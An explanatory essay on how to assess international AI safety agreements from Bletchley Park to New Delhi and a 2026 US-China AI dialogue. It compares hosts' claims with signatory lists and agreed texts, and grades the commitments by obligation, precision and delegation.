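# Judging international AI safety agreements: what governments claim and what independent assessments find

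## The agreements made since 2023 and what each contains

International AI safety agreements are documents in which governments, and sometimes companies, state how they intend to address the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The best known came out of four summits: Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The first two dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Paris and New Delhi covered a much wider range of issues, including jobs, energy use and poorer countries' access to computing power.

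None of these meetings produced a treaty. Governments endorsed non-binding declarations, and companies made promises that no court or regulator can enforce as such. Host governments have presented these agreements as achievements, while many researchers and campaigners have been less impressed, and the two sides often measure different things.

### The four summits

The British government held the first AI safety summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records about 150 attendees, including ministers, company executives and academics. On the opening day, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a joint declaration that recognised frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and resolved to study the danger together. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023)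 lists both the United States and China as endorsers. New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and the leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its release. China was not among the ten countries. The UK government, as host, recorded what the group agreed in *Safety Testing* (2023). Britain also launched an AI safety institute at the summit, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. A further statement from the UK government as chair, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), recorded the countries' support for a scientific report on frontier AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led this work, which became the International AI Safety Report.

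South Korea and the UK co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer Ministerial Statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both the leaders' and the ministers' texts. Unlike the Bletchley list, the ministers' list includes Mexico and New Zealand but not Brazil, China or Ireland.

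Seoul produced a leaders' declaration with 11 signatories and a ministers' text with 28 endorsers, so participation hardly fell from the 29 signatories at Bletchley. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, overstates the drop by comparing Bletchley's 29 with only the 11 from the leaders' declaration.

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies also agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will measure severe risks from its models and what it will do at set thresholds. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined days before the Paris summit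 opened.

France and India chaired the Paris meeting of 10 and 11 February 2025. By CSIS's count, 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the resulting *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025). The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. A British spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The United States gave no official reason, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. CSIS relays reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These reports are second-hand, but they fit the speech Vice President JD Vance gave there against heavy regulation.

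The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in a developing country and by far the largest. Its declaration has more signatories than any earlier text, but the reported totals vary. An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today gave 86 countries when the declaration was published on 21 February, after India had delayed it by a day to collect more signatures. The Indian government's figure for that date was 88 countries and international organisations. Three days later, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined and the total was 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. China and all the G7 countries endorsed the declaration, including the United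 States, which had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) links this reversal to the fact that the text is voluntary.

Companies also made commitments in New Delhi. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. They promised to publish data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* gives the next summit as the deadline for the usage data.

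The table sets out the main documents. A country missing from a list of signatories did not necessarily refuse to sign, since the host may not have invited it to that session. The clear case of refusal was at the Paris summit.

| Summit | Document | Who endorsed it | Who did not | What they undertook | Text or list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | No refusal on record among those attending | Governments: identify shared risks from frontier AI and build policies at home to meet them | UK government |
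| Bletchley Park | Chair's statement on safety testing | The UK as chair, reporting on a session of ten countries, the EU and AI companies | China not listed | Governments: build capacity to test models before and after release. Companies: share responsibility for testing | UK government |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and annexed Statement of Intent | Ten countries and the EU | China not listed | Governments: support safety institutes and link them in a network | Australian government |
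| Seoul | Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Brazil, China and Ireland not listed | Governments: work out at what point risks from a model become severe, aiming for proposals before Paris | Australian government |
| Seoul | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, then 20 | | Companies: publish safety frameworks, and withhold a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds | AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) |
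| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 61 countries and regional blocs | US and UK refused | Governments: launch a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories on AI and jobs | CSIS |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | All G7 countries and China signed | Governments: cooperate on access, skills and trustworthy AI through voluntary initiatives | India's Ministry of External Affairs |
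| New Delhi | Frontier AI Impact Commitments | US and Indian AI companies | | Companies: publish usage data and improve tests across languages | The Asia Group |

The United States endorsed the main declarations from the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi summits, but not the one from Paris. China endorsed all of these except the Seoul declaration.

### The UN Global Dialogue and the next summit

Some European officials told CSIS after the Paris summit that they were thinking of asking for an end to the summits. The series has continued, and Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in 2027. The UN General Assembly has also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first international forum on AI in which all 193 member states took part.

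Unlike the summits, where the host chooses the guests and agenda, the Dialogue is based on a General Assembly resolution and is open to every member state. Its July agenda covered the opportunities of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights with human oversight. More than 1,500 written submissions arrived beforehand. Governments gave top priority to help with building capacity, while most other groups put safety first.

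A scientific panel of 40 members, which Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report at the meeting. The two chairs declined to recommend policies, saying that doing so would politicise the evidence. At a discussion held later in July by the Brookings Institution's forum on AI cooperation, several participants thought the meeting was a fair start, and others found it abstract. The organisers published these remarks without names, so the remarks show little more than a range of opinion.

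The Dialogue has universal membership, but its future is also uncertain. Its current mandate covers no session after the next one, in New York in May 2027, and China is building a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

### Kinds of document, and what "non-binding" means

A treaty is an agreement by which states accept duties under international law. Governments negotiate and sign it, and each state then usually ratifies it, often with a vote in its parliament. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong against the other parties, who can sometimes take it to court. Many treaties lack penalties, so they differ from other agreements mainly in the legal duty they create. At the time of the Bletchley summit, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU,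 was negotiating a treaty on AI. The British chair's summary welcomed this work, although the treaty did not come out of the summit series.

A declaration is a joint statement that governments endorse at a summit. The signatories negotiate its wording and are responsible for it, but it does not legally bind them. Lawyers often call written international norms of this kind soft law.

A chair's statement is even weaker evidence of agreement, because the host writes it and the other participants do not sign it. The British summary of Bletchley, for example, combines points on which participants agreed with ideas that some participants merely raised, such as a presumption that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe. A reader who quotes the summary as "what countries agreed at Bletchley" can easily mistake a suggestion for an agreement.

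Company promises such as those made in Seoul are voluntary. Governments announced them and keep the list of signatories, but the companies define their own thresholds and write their own frameworks. A company that fails to publish its framework breaks its commitment, but the text sets no fine.

In practice, "non-binding" means that no state has to ratify the text, no court hears complaints under it and ignoring it carries no penalty. The procedure for joining can be light, as it was when the EU endorsed the Paris statement. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the steps, which include no parliamentary vote. The European Commission obtained authority to negotiate on 2 December 2024, took drafts to a working party of national officials three times in January, and submitted the final version on 4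 February. Member states had finished voting by the evening of 6 February, all in favour, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025).

A government can also endorse such a text while rejecting international rules altogether. The United States supported the New Delhi Declaration, but the day before it came out, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

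Signatures matter to governments. Otherwise Britain and the United States would have had no reason to refuse to sign in Paris, and India would have had no reason to wait a day for a few more signatures. Governments evidently expect a signature to be read as a statement of their policy, and expect others to hold them to it in argument, if not in law. That expectation may or may not change what anyone does.

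### Kept, caused, and safer

People who ask whether one of these agreements "worked" may mean any of three questions. The first is about compliance, or whether a party did what it agreed to in the text. The second is about effectiveness, or how far the agreement itself caused a change, which has to be judged against the counterfactual of what the parties would have done without it. The third is whether that change reduced risk. Effectiveness in its full sense includes reducing the problem, but it is best to ask about risk separately because behaviour can change without making the danger any smaller.

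Suppose ten companies promise at a summit to let outside testers examine every new model before release. A year later, eight are doing so. Six of the eight had hired testers before the summit and would have kept them on anyway, so the promise changed the behavior of two. One of the two gives its testers a weekend and releases its model before reading their report. The other learns from its testers that its model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and delays the release until it has fixed the problem.

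In this story, eight of the ten companies complied. The agreement changed the behaviour of two companies and made the world safer in one case. The host government can announce that 80 per cent of companies kept their word, a critic can reply that most of them would have done the same without the summit, and both would be right. An agreement can also affect a company that breaks it. For example, one of the two remaining companies might have tested its model a month late, but would never have tested it without the agreement.

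Evidence is harder to find for effectiveness than for compliance, and hardest to find for risk reduction. To judge compliance, outsiders need a record of what the parties did, which they can often assemble from published documents. To judge effectiveness, they have to estimate what would have happened without the agreement. To judge risk reduction, they also need some measure of the danger itself, which is difficult to get because a prevented disaster looks much like one that was never going to occur.

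Judging the Seoul commitments requires asking what companies would have done without them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the first company safety frameworks to September 2023, eight months before the sixteen companies promised to publish them. Depth is the usual term for how far an agreement asks parties to depart from what they would have done anyway. The promise to publish had little depth for a company that already had a framework, and a good deal more for a company that had none.

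## How host governments present summit outcomes

The host government is usually the first to tell the public what a summit achieved, often before outsiders have read the agreement closely. To judge that account, a reader needs to start with the host's exact words and restate them as a claim that evidence could disprove.

The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) quotes Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, calling the Bletchley Declaration "a landmark achievement" in which the greatest AI powers agreed that understanding the risks was urgent. He added that this would help secure the future of "our children and grandchildren". "Landmark" is praise, which no fact could refute. Readers can check the claim about the leading AI powers against the list of endorsers, which includes the United States and China. The remark about grandchildren is a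 prediction about risk that nobody knows how to test. Because Sunak made all three claims in a single sentence, a reader who has confirmed the agreement may feel that he has confirmed the rest.

A good rewording of a host's claim leaves out the adjectives and specifies who will do what by when. For example, "Countries will work together on AI safety" might become "by the next summit, at least ten signatories will have published joint tests of the same model". If the host's statement doesn't support any version this specific, the host has claimed less than it seemed to.

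### The evidence that hosts offer

Hosts at the four summits relied on much the same evidence. They said the agreement was the first of its kind, pointed out how many had signed it and that rivals were among them, and announced investments, new institutions and another summit.

The British government particularly emphasized firsts. It described Bletchley as a "world-first agreement" and its safety institute as the first in the world. Sunak called the Seoul company commitments "a world first" in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. A spokesperson said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". In the ministers' text from the same summit, countries agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds.

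A host government's claim to a "historic first" is usually true, because the host chooses the category. AI companies had made safety promises before the Seoul summit, as the British and Korean governments acknowledged in their announcement, which mentions the American voluntary commitments and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. At Seoul, one Chinese and two Emirati companies accepted the same terms as American and European ones for the first time. That is a real change, but a much narrower one than "historic first" suggests, and an agreement can be the first of its kind while requiring very little.

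Signatures are better evidence, particularly when rivals sign. A week after Bletchley, the British government told members in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the 28 signatories represented most of the world's population and economy. This is correct, though much of that population is in India and China, which together have about a third of the world's people. Both the United States and China signed, which shows that they could accept the same wording but may also mean that the wording required neither to give anything up.

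A host government's announcement can make a missing signatory easy to overlook. China had signed in November, but in May it attended the Seoul summit without signing the ministers' statement. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, published by the UK government as a host, reported that China had "participated in-person" and had taken part in that day's discussions. Both claims are accurate, but a reader has to check the list of signatories to notice that China did not sign.

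The governments also described the sixteen companies at Seoul as the most significant AI companies in the world. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese developer in the group; Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not among them. The governments printed 22 endorsements below the ministers' remarks. Thirteen came from executives or advisers of companies that had just signed, one from an industry body, and eight from outsiders. One of the outsiders, Yoshua Bengio, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but wrote that other regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

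France could not promote its signatures as strongly after the United States and Britain refused to sign. The statement published by the Élysée opens with attendance instead, citing participants from over 100 countries. Far fewer countries signed. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* puts the number at 58, slightly below CSIS's count, which includes regional blocs.

Investment totals get the most prominent headlines. Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI in his closing address in Paris, and French Tech Journal's *AI Summit for Action Day 1* describes the speech as an attempt to make France Europe's leading destination for AI development. For the New Delhi summit, Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* reports over $250 billion for infrastructure and about $20 billion from venture capital firms. Britain's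 earlier report to Parliament on the Bletchley summit listed smaller sums of £118 million for AI skills and £100 million for health research.

Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected over $200 billion of investment within two years. But by far the largest pledges, from two Indian conglomerates, cover much longer periods. Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani $100 billion by 2035. If they spend at an even pace, the two will together invest roughly $50 billion in the first two years. Microsoft's promise of $50 billion by 2030 covers the whole developing world and builds on $17.5 billion it committed to India the year before.

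These totals show that companies were willing to make a public pledge at the summit, but not that the money is new, that it will arrive, or that the declaration influenced it. Companies could build data centres without 88 signatures on a statement of principles. The totals are also poor evidence of safety. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet call the Paris summit "a successful fundraiser" and argue that the race to invest is likely to make the risks worse.

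New institutions are more relevant to safety, but the summit did not always create them. Sunak had announced the British AI safety institute a week before the Bletchley meeting, so it was a British decision that the summit helped publicise. The Paris outcomes included an observatory of AI's energy use under the International Energy Agency. *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, by the British trade association techUK, also lists Current AI, a $400 million fund for public-interest projects, and a coalition of 91 partners on AI's environmental impact. In New Delhi, governments called for a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. On the day a new body is announced, outsiders can confirm only that someone intends to set it up. A budget and staff are better evidence than an announcement, and a first publication is better still.

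The promise of another summit is the easiest to check. Britain said that a Korean meeting within six months and a French one within a year would ensure "an enduring legacy" for Bletchley. The Korean meeting took place a few weeks late and the French one a few months late. But each host sets its own agenda, and Campos and Touzet note that the French programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris.

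### Counting the signatories in New Delhi

The number of signatories should be the simplest of these claims, but the New Delhi Declaration shows how it goes wrong. On Friday 20 February 2026, when the text was due, Vaishnaw told reporters that more than 70 had signed and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The government published the declaration on Saturday evening with 88 signatories.

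Babushahi's *88 countries and international organisations have signed declaration of AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported Vaishnaw's explanation that the 88 were 86 countries and two international organisations. The official release correctly said "88 countries and international organisations", but some outlets shortened this to 88 countries. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) has "88 Countries" in its headline and Vaishnaw's breakdown in the article, and Business Standard's summary line also has 88 countries. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) gave a different figure in its headline, although the story quoted the official 88.

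Three more countries joined in the following days, bringing the total to 91 endorsers (89 countries and the same two organisations).

An error of two does little harm, and readers can avoid it by using a dated list and counting states separately from organisations. Interpreting the count is harder. Vaishnaw said that the entire world had accepted Prime Minister Narendra Modi's vision of AI, but the 90 countries now on the foreign ministry's list are slightly fewer than half of the UN's members. The official release's phrase, "broad-based global consensus", is easier to defend because the list includes India, China, the United States and the rest of the G7.

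The wording was probably settled before the last governments signed, a day late, since Vaishnaw was already speaking on Friday of a "huge consensus on the declaration". The later signatures show that more governments found the text acceptable, but they did not make it more demanding. A host who wants as many signatures as possible has a reason to keep demands low, since each one may put a government off signing.

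### The case for a voluntary agreement

S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's IT ministry who led the work on the declaration, defended it soon after the summit in an interview with the Indian business newspaper Mint. He thought people worried too much about whether it was binding. "Ultimately, it is adherence to the declaration that will be important and relevant," he said. He thought countries that commit voluntarily would probably achieve more than countries that are compelled. A binding agreement would require a treaty, and he doubted that treaties still bind anyone, citing the World Trade Organization.

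He did not elaborate, but the example is a good one. The WTO has binding rules and panels to enforce them. Its appeals body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. A government that loses a trade dispute can now stall the ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

There are also arguments in favour of the official accounts. A treaty can take years to negotiate and ratify, and frontier AI changed enormously in the two and a quarter years between Bletchley and New Delhi. The United States signed in New Delhi while rejecting global governance of AI outright, so a treaty may realistically include neither the United States nor China, whereas a voluntary text can include both. Outsiders can also cite a written promise when judging what its signatories do. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of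 AI, a research institute, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Ministers' claims were also sometimes modest. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, called the Bletchley Declaration "an important first step", so it would be unfair to fault it for not being a treaty.

Anushree Verma, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, took the other side before the summit, telling Mint that earlier declarations had led to little because there was no binding agreement like the Paris climate accord. Her example partly supports Krishnan, because although the Paris treaty requires governments to submit plans for cutting emissions, each government chooses its own target and faces no legal penalty for missing it.

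Krishnan is right that legal force does not guarantee compliance, but it does not follow that voluntary agreements work as well as treaties. To show that, he would have to compare how often governments keep each kind of promise, and he discusses only one troubled treaty system. If adherence is what counts, as he argues, nobody, including the host, could call the declaration a success in February 2026, because no government had had time to adhere to it.

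Governments also cannot adhere to a commitment unless it is definite. In the New Delhi text, they "take note" of a charter on wider access to AI resources, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. A government that ignores the charter has therefore not broken a commitment. By contrast, when a WTO member breaks a tariff rule, other members can identify the rule.

### Why hosts claim so much

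In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game that a leader plays at two tables at once. The leader faces foreign governments at one table and, at the other, the people whose support he needs at home, such as party colleagues, ministries, business and voters. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that would get enough support at home, and a deal is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap. A leader may want the deal because it is good for the country, because it raises his standing at home, or because it helps him carry through a policy he already favoured.

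Putnam was writing mainly about deals that need approval at home, where a leader who gives away too much can lose the vote. A summit declaration on AI needs no vote, so almost any mild text falls within every government's win-set (the deals acceptable at home), and negotiating one is fairly easy. Leaders still benefit at home on the day of the announcement, long before anyone can tell whether the agreement has changed anything. The host has the most to gain from the announcement, and also the most to lose if the summit looks empty, because it paid for the event.

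Host governments appear to present summit outcomes partly for domestic audiences. Sunak had to face a general election by January 2025, and his government told Parliament that its summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". A chapter of the French hosts' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* is titled "France: a global leader in artificial intelligence". CSIS observes that the breadth of the Paris meeting made consensus harder to reach but helped France attract investment, which suggests that domestic interests sometimes came first. Vaishnaw credited the result in New Delhi to the prime minister's vision. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) lists among that summit's results a Guinness World Record for 250,946 students pledging within 24 hours to use AI responsibly, which seems to have little diplomatic value.

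Other participants have little reason to correct the host, since they have to justify their own attendance and signatures. Britain's announcement of the Bletchley Declaration quotes only two foreign governments, France and South Korea, which were to host the next two summits.

A motive to exaggerate does not show that a particular claim is false, but it is a reason to look for the parts of the claim that outsiders can verify. Campaigners have incentives too, and an organisation that raises money to fight a danger may be slow to admit that a government has reduced it.

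### Two accounts of one agreement

After most summits, only the host government publishes an official account. The American and Chinese governments each published one after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, so the two accounts can be compared.

The American and Chinese accounts of the summit agree on the main points. Both governments said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese version, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and schedules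 the next exchange "in November 2026". Only the American wording would have allowed a meeting before November.

President Trump thinks that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi had "seemed to like" it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry continued to speak of artificial intelligence.

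The governments also tied the agreement to different policies. China presented it as a step towards global rules for AI, while the United States presented it as a deal that left its lead intact. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for the global governance of AI and said the United Nations should have a central role in that governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", that it was leading by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

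If a point appears in both governments' accounts, a reader can be fairly confident that they agreed to it. A point that appears in only one, such as the new name, is that government's claim until the other confirms it. Here the accounts share only three points: a dialogue, an exchange due by the end of November and an incident channel.

Even the overlap is hard to test. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose. Without a date, the statement that the two countries "agreed to establish" a channel cannot be proven false, however long they wait.

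The promised exchange has a deadline, but neither government defined what would count as an exchange. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). That was more specific than anything in the September texts. Nine days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for closer coordination on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On a generous reading, those remarks could count as the exchange. A stricter reading would require officials from both sides to meet with AI on their agenda. It is best to choose between these readings before the deadline, because afterwards it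 will be tempting to pick the one that suits one's view of the two governments.

### One claim from each summit

The table restates one official claim from each summit in a form that could be proved false. These versions are stricter than the originals, so the hosts might object that they never promised so much. If they do, it would be useful for them to state the smaller promise they meant.

| Summit | What the host claimed | Testable version | What would show it to be false |
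|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Further summits would ensure "an enduring legacy" of international action on AI risks | At each of the next two summits, governments including the United States and China endorsed a text mainly about the risks of frontier AI | A later summit with a different main subject, or a text that either country did not endorse |
| Seoul, 2024 | The companies "will provide transparency and accountability" on their plans | By 10 February 2025, each of the sixteen companies had published a framework with risk thresholds and the action it would take at each | A company with no published framework by that date, or a framework without thresholds |
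| Paris, 2025 | France had secured €109 billion of private investment in AI | By the dates they gave, the investors had spent €109 billion on AI projects in France that they had not announced before the summit | Spending below the total, or a total that includes older projects |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Countries intend to adhere to the declaration, and adherence is what matters | By the Geneva summit in 2027, the Trusted AI Commons is open to users and at least half of the signatory countries have contributed to it | No working platform by then, or contributions from only a few countries |

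## Comparing an official claim with the text agreed

Once readers have put a host's claim into testable form, they can compare it with the text the parties agreed. Most summit texts are a few pages long and free to read online, but they are hard to interpret because diplomats look for wording that governments with different aims can all accept. It helps to work out what each sentence would oblige anyone to do.

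### Questions to ask of each sentence

- Who must act? Sometimes the signatories are talking about other people. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about how they will manage dangerous capabilities. They mainly mean AI companies, which did not endorse the Declaration, so once the governments have done their encouraging nobody has to do anything more.
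- What must they do? The main verb usually settles this. A government that "recognises" or "notes" something states a belief, and keeps its word by going on believing it. A government that "resolves" or "plans" to do something describes an aim. Only a party that "will", "undertakes to" or "commits to" do something has promised conduct.
- By when? Nobody can be late with a promise that has no date.
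- Who can check? Outsiders can see whether a company has published a document. They cannot see what it decided about a model it never announced.
- Which words weaken it? The usual ones are "as appropriate", "where possible", "depending on their circumstances" and "in due course".

Governments can have good reasons to qualify a promise. In the Bletchley session statement on testing, they planned to share their results "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". "Safely" and "securely" serve a purpose, because a report on how a model helps someone make a virus should not go to everyone, and outsiders can argue about whether a government is applying those words honestly. "Appropriately" adds only room to refuse. If the party that made a promise also decides whether its conditions are met, the promise depends on that party's willingness to keep it.

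Weak verbs can also pile up. In the same statement, governments "will plan to collaborate with one another", which commits them to making plans.

A quick way to test a sentence in an agreement is to ask what a government would have to do, or stop doing, for even its allies to admit that it had broken its word. If nothing comes to mind, the sentence contains no obligation, however solemn it sounds.

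### Obligation, precision and delegation

Political scientists and lawyers have a more formal way of grading such texts. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed three scales: obligation, precision and delegation.

Obligation means that a rule legally binds states or other actors, so that others can judge their conduct by the rules and procedures of international law. The strongest form is an unconditional duty, such as the treaty article that makes an embassy's archives inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". Duties with escape clauses are weaker. Language that only urges is weaker still, as in the article that asks members of the International Monetary Fund to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies. Obligation is weakest when the parties state explicitly that the text does not bind them.

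Rules are precise when they "unambiguously define the conduct they require, authorize, or proscribe". With the least precise rules, nobody can determine whether a party has complied.

Delegation means that the parties have given someone else authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or perhaps make further rules. A court with binding powers ranks highest, a body that monitors states and publicises what they do ranks well below it, and a mere forum for negotiation ranks lowest.

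Agreements can rank high or low separately on how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they give to outside bodies. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and human rights, was explicitly non-binding and delegated little authority, but it was moderately precise. It is a useful comparison for AI declarations because it shows that governments can write fairly definite promises without making them law.

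None of the scales measures how much an agreement requires. Abbott and colleagues deliberately kept that separate, along with compliance, and took no view on whether more legalised agreements are better. A non-binding declaration and a treaty can have the same content, and a precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. In their example, drivers normally do 50 miles an hour and take "slowly" to mean 40, so a sign reading "drive slowly" slows them down but a limit of 55 does not.

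Adding the three grades together would also be a mistake. *The Concept of International Delegation*, a later article, warns that precision can indicate a low level of delegation. When states negotiated the charter of the International Criminal Court in 1998, for instance, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime to leave the court less to decide.

AI summit texts nearly always have low obligation and delegation, so they differ mainly in precision. Precision also matters more here than in national law, where courts gradually give a vague statute a definite meaning. In most international affairs, as Abbott and colleagues point out, the parties themselves interpret the vague rules meant to restrain them.

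### Four commitments from Bletchley and Seoul

In a central sentence of the Bletchley Declaration, countries "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" on the risks of frontier AI, to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The UK government's published text gives no date for any of this and names nobody to check it. The Declaration also doesn't record how much countries were already cooperating, so it provides no baseline for judging whether cooperation has intensified. "Act" is the only verb here that could change what happens to a model, but "as appropriate" lets each government decide whether to act at all. A country could breach the commitment by walking out of every international discussion of AI safety, but it is difficult to describe a lesser breach.

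The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments are much more definite. In the copy archived by AGORA, companies undertake to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France". Each company had to publish by a deadline that turned out to be 10 February 2025, and anyone can check online whether it did. The weak point is the word "framework", since a company could use it for a two-page statement of good intentions. Other clauses make this harder by calling for thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, an explanation of how the company chose them, and specific examples.

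Clause IV contains the most striking promise in the document. "In the extreme", companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The commitment is firm and clear, but each company sets its own thresholds under clause II, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate". The company also assesses whether its model has crossed them. The opening paragraph allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public, so a company whose model exceeds a threshold can raise the threshold.

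Summaries of clause IV tended to omit this detail. The UK government announced that companies would not develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", which sounds like one standard for everybody. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* referred to "specific agreed-upon thresholds", although there were none. Tech Monitor correctly reported that the companies had not agreed on a common and precise definition. A company with a high threshold can therefore release a model that a more cautious rival would have to withhold, without either company breaching clause IV.

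Under Clause VII, companies will "provide public transparency" on how they carry out the other clauses, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company itself makes that judgement. If it withholds something, it "should" still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government, again "as appropriate". A company that published nothing and gave no reason would be in breach, but one that published very little and cited commercial sensitivity would be hard to fault on the text alone.

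The table rates legal obligation as low for every commitment, since neither text is binding. But a company that publicly "commits not to" do something makes a stronger commitment than a government that "resolves" to cooperate. The legal obligation scale doesn't capture that difference, so the table also lists the verb used in each commitment.

| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | What would count as a breach |
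|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: cooperate on frontier AI risks | Low ("resolve") | Low | Low: future summits serve as a forum | Leaving all international discussion of AI safety |
| Seoul: publish a framework by the Paris summit | Low ("undertake") | High on the date, moderate on the content | None, though anyone can look | No framework in public by 10 February 2025 |
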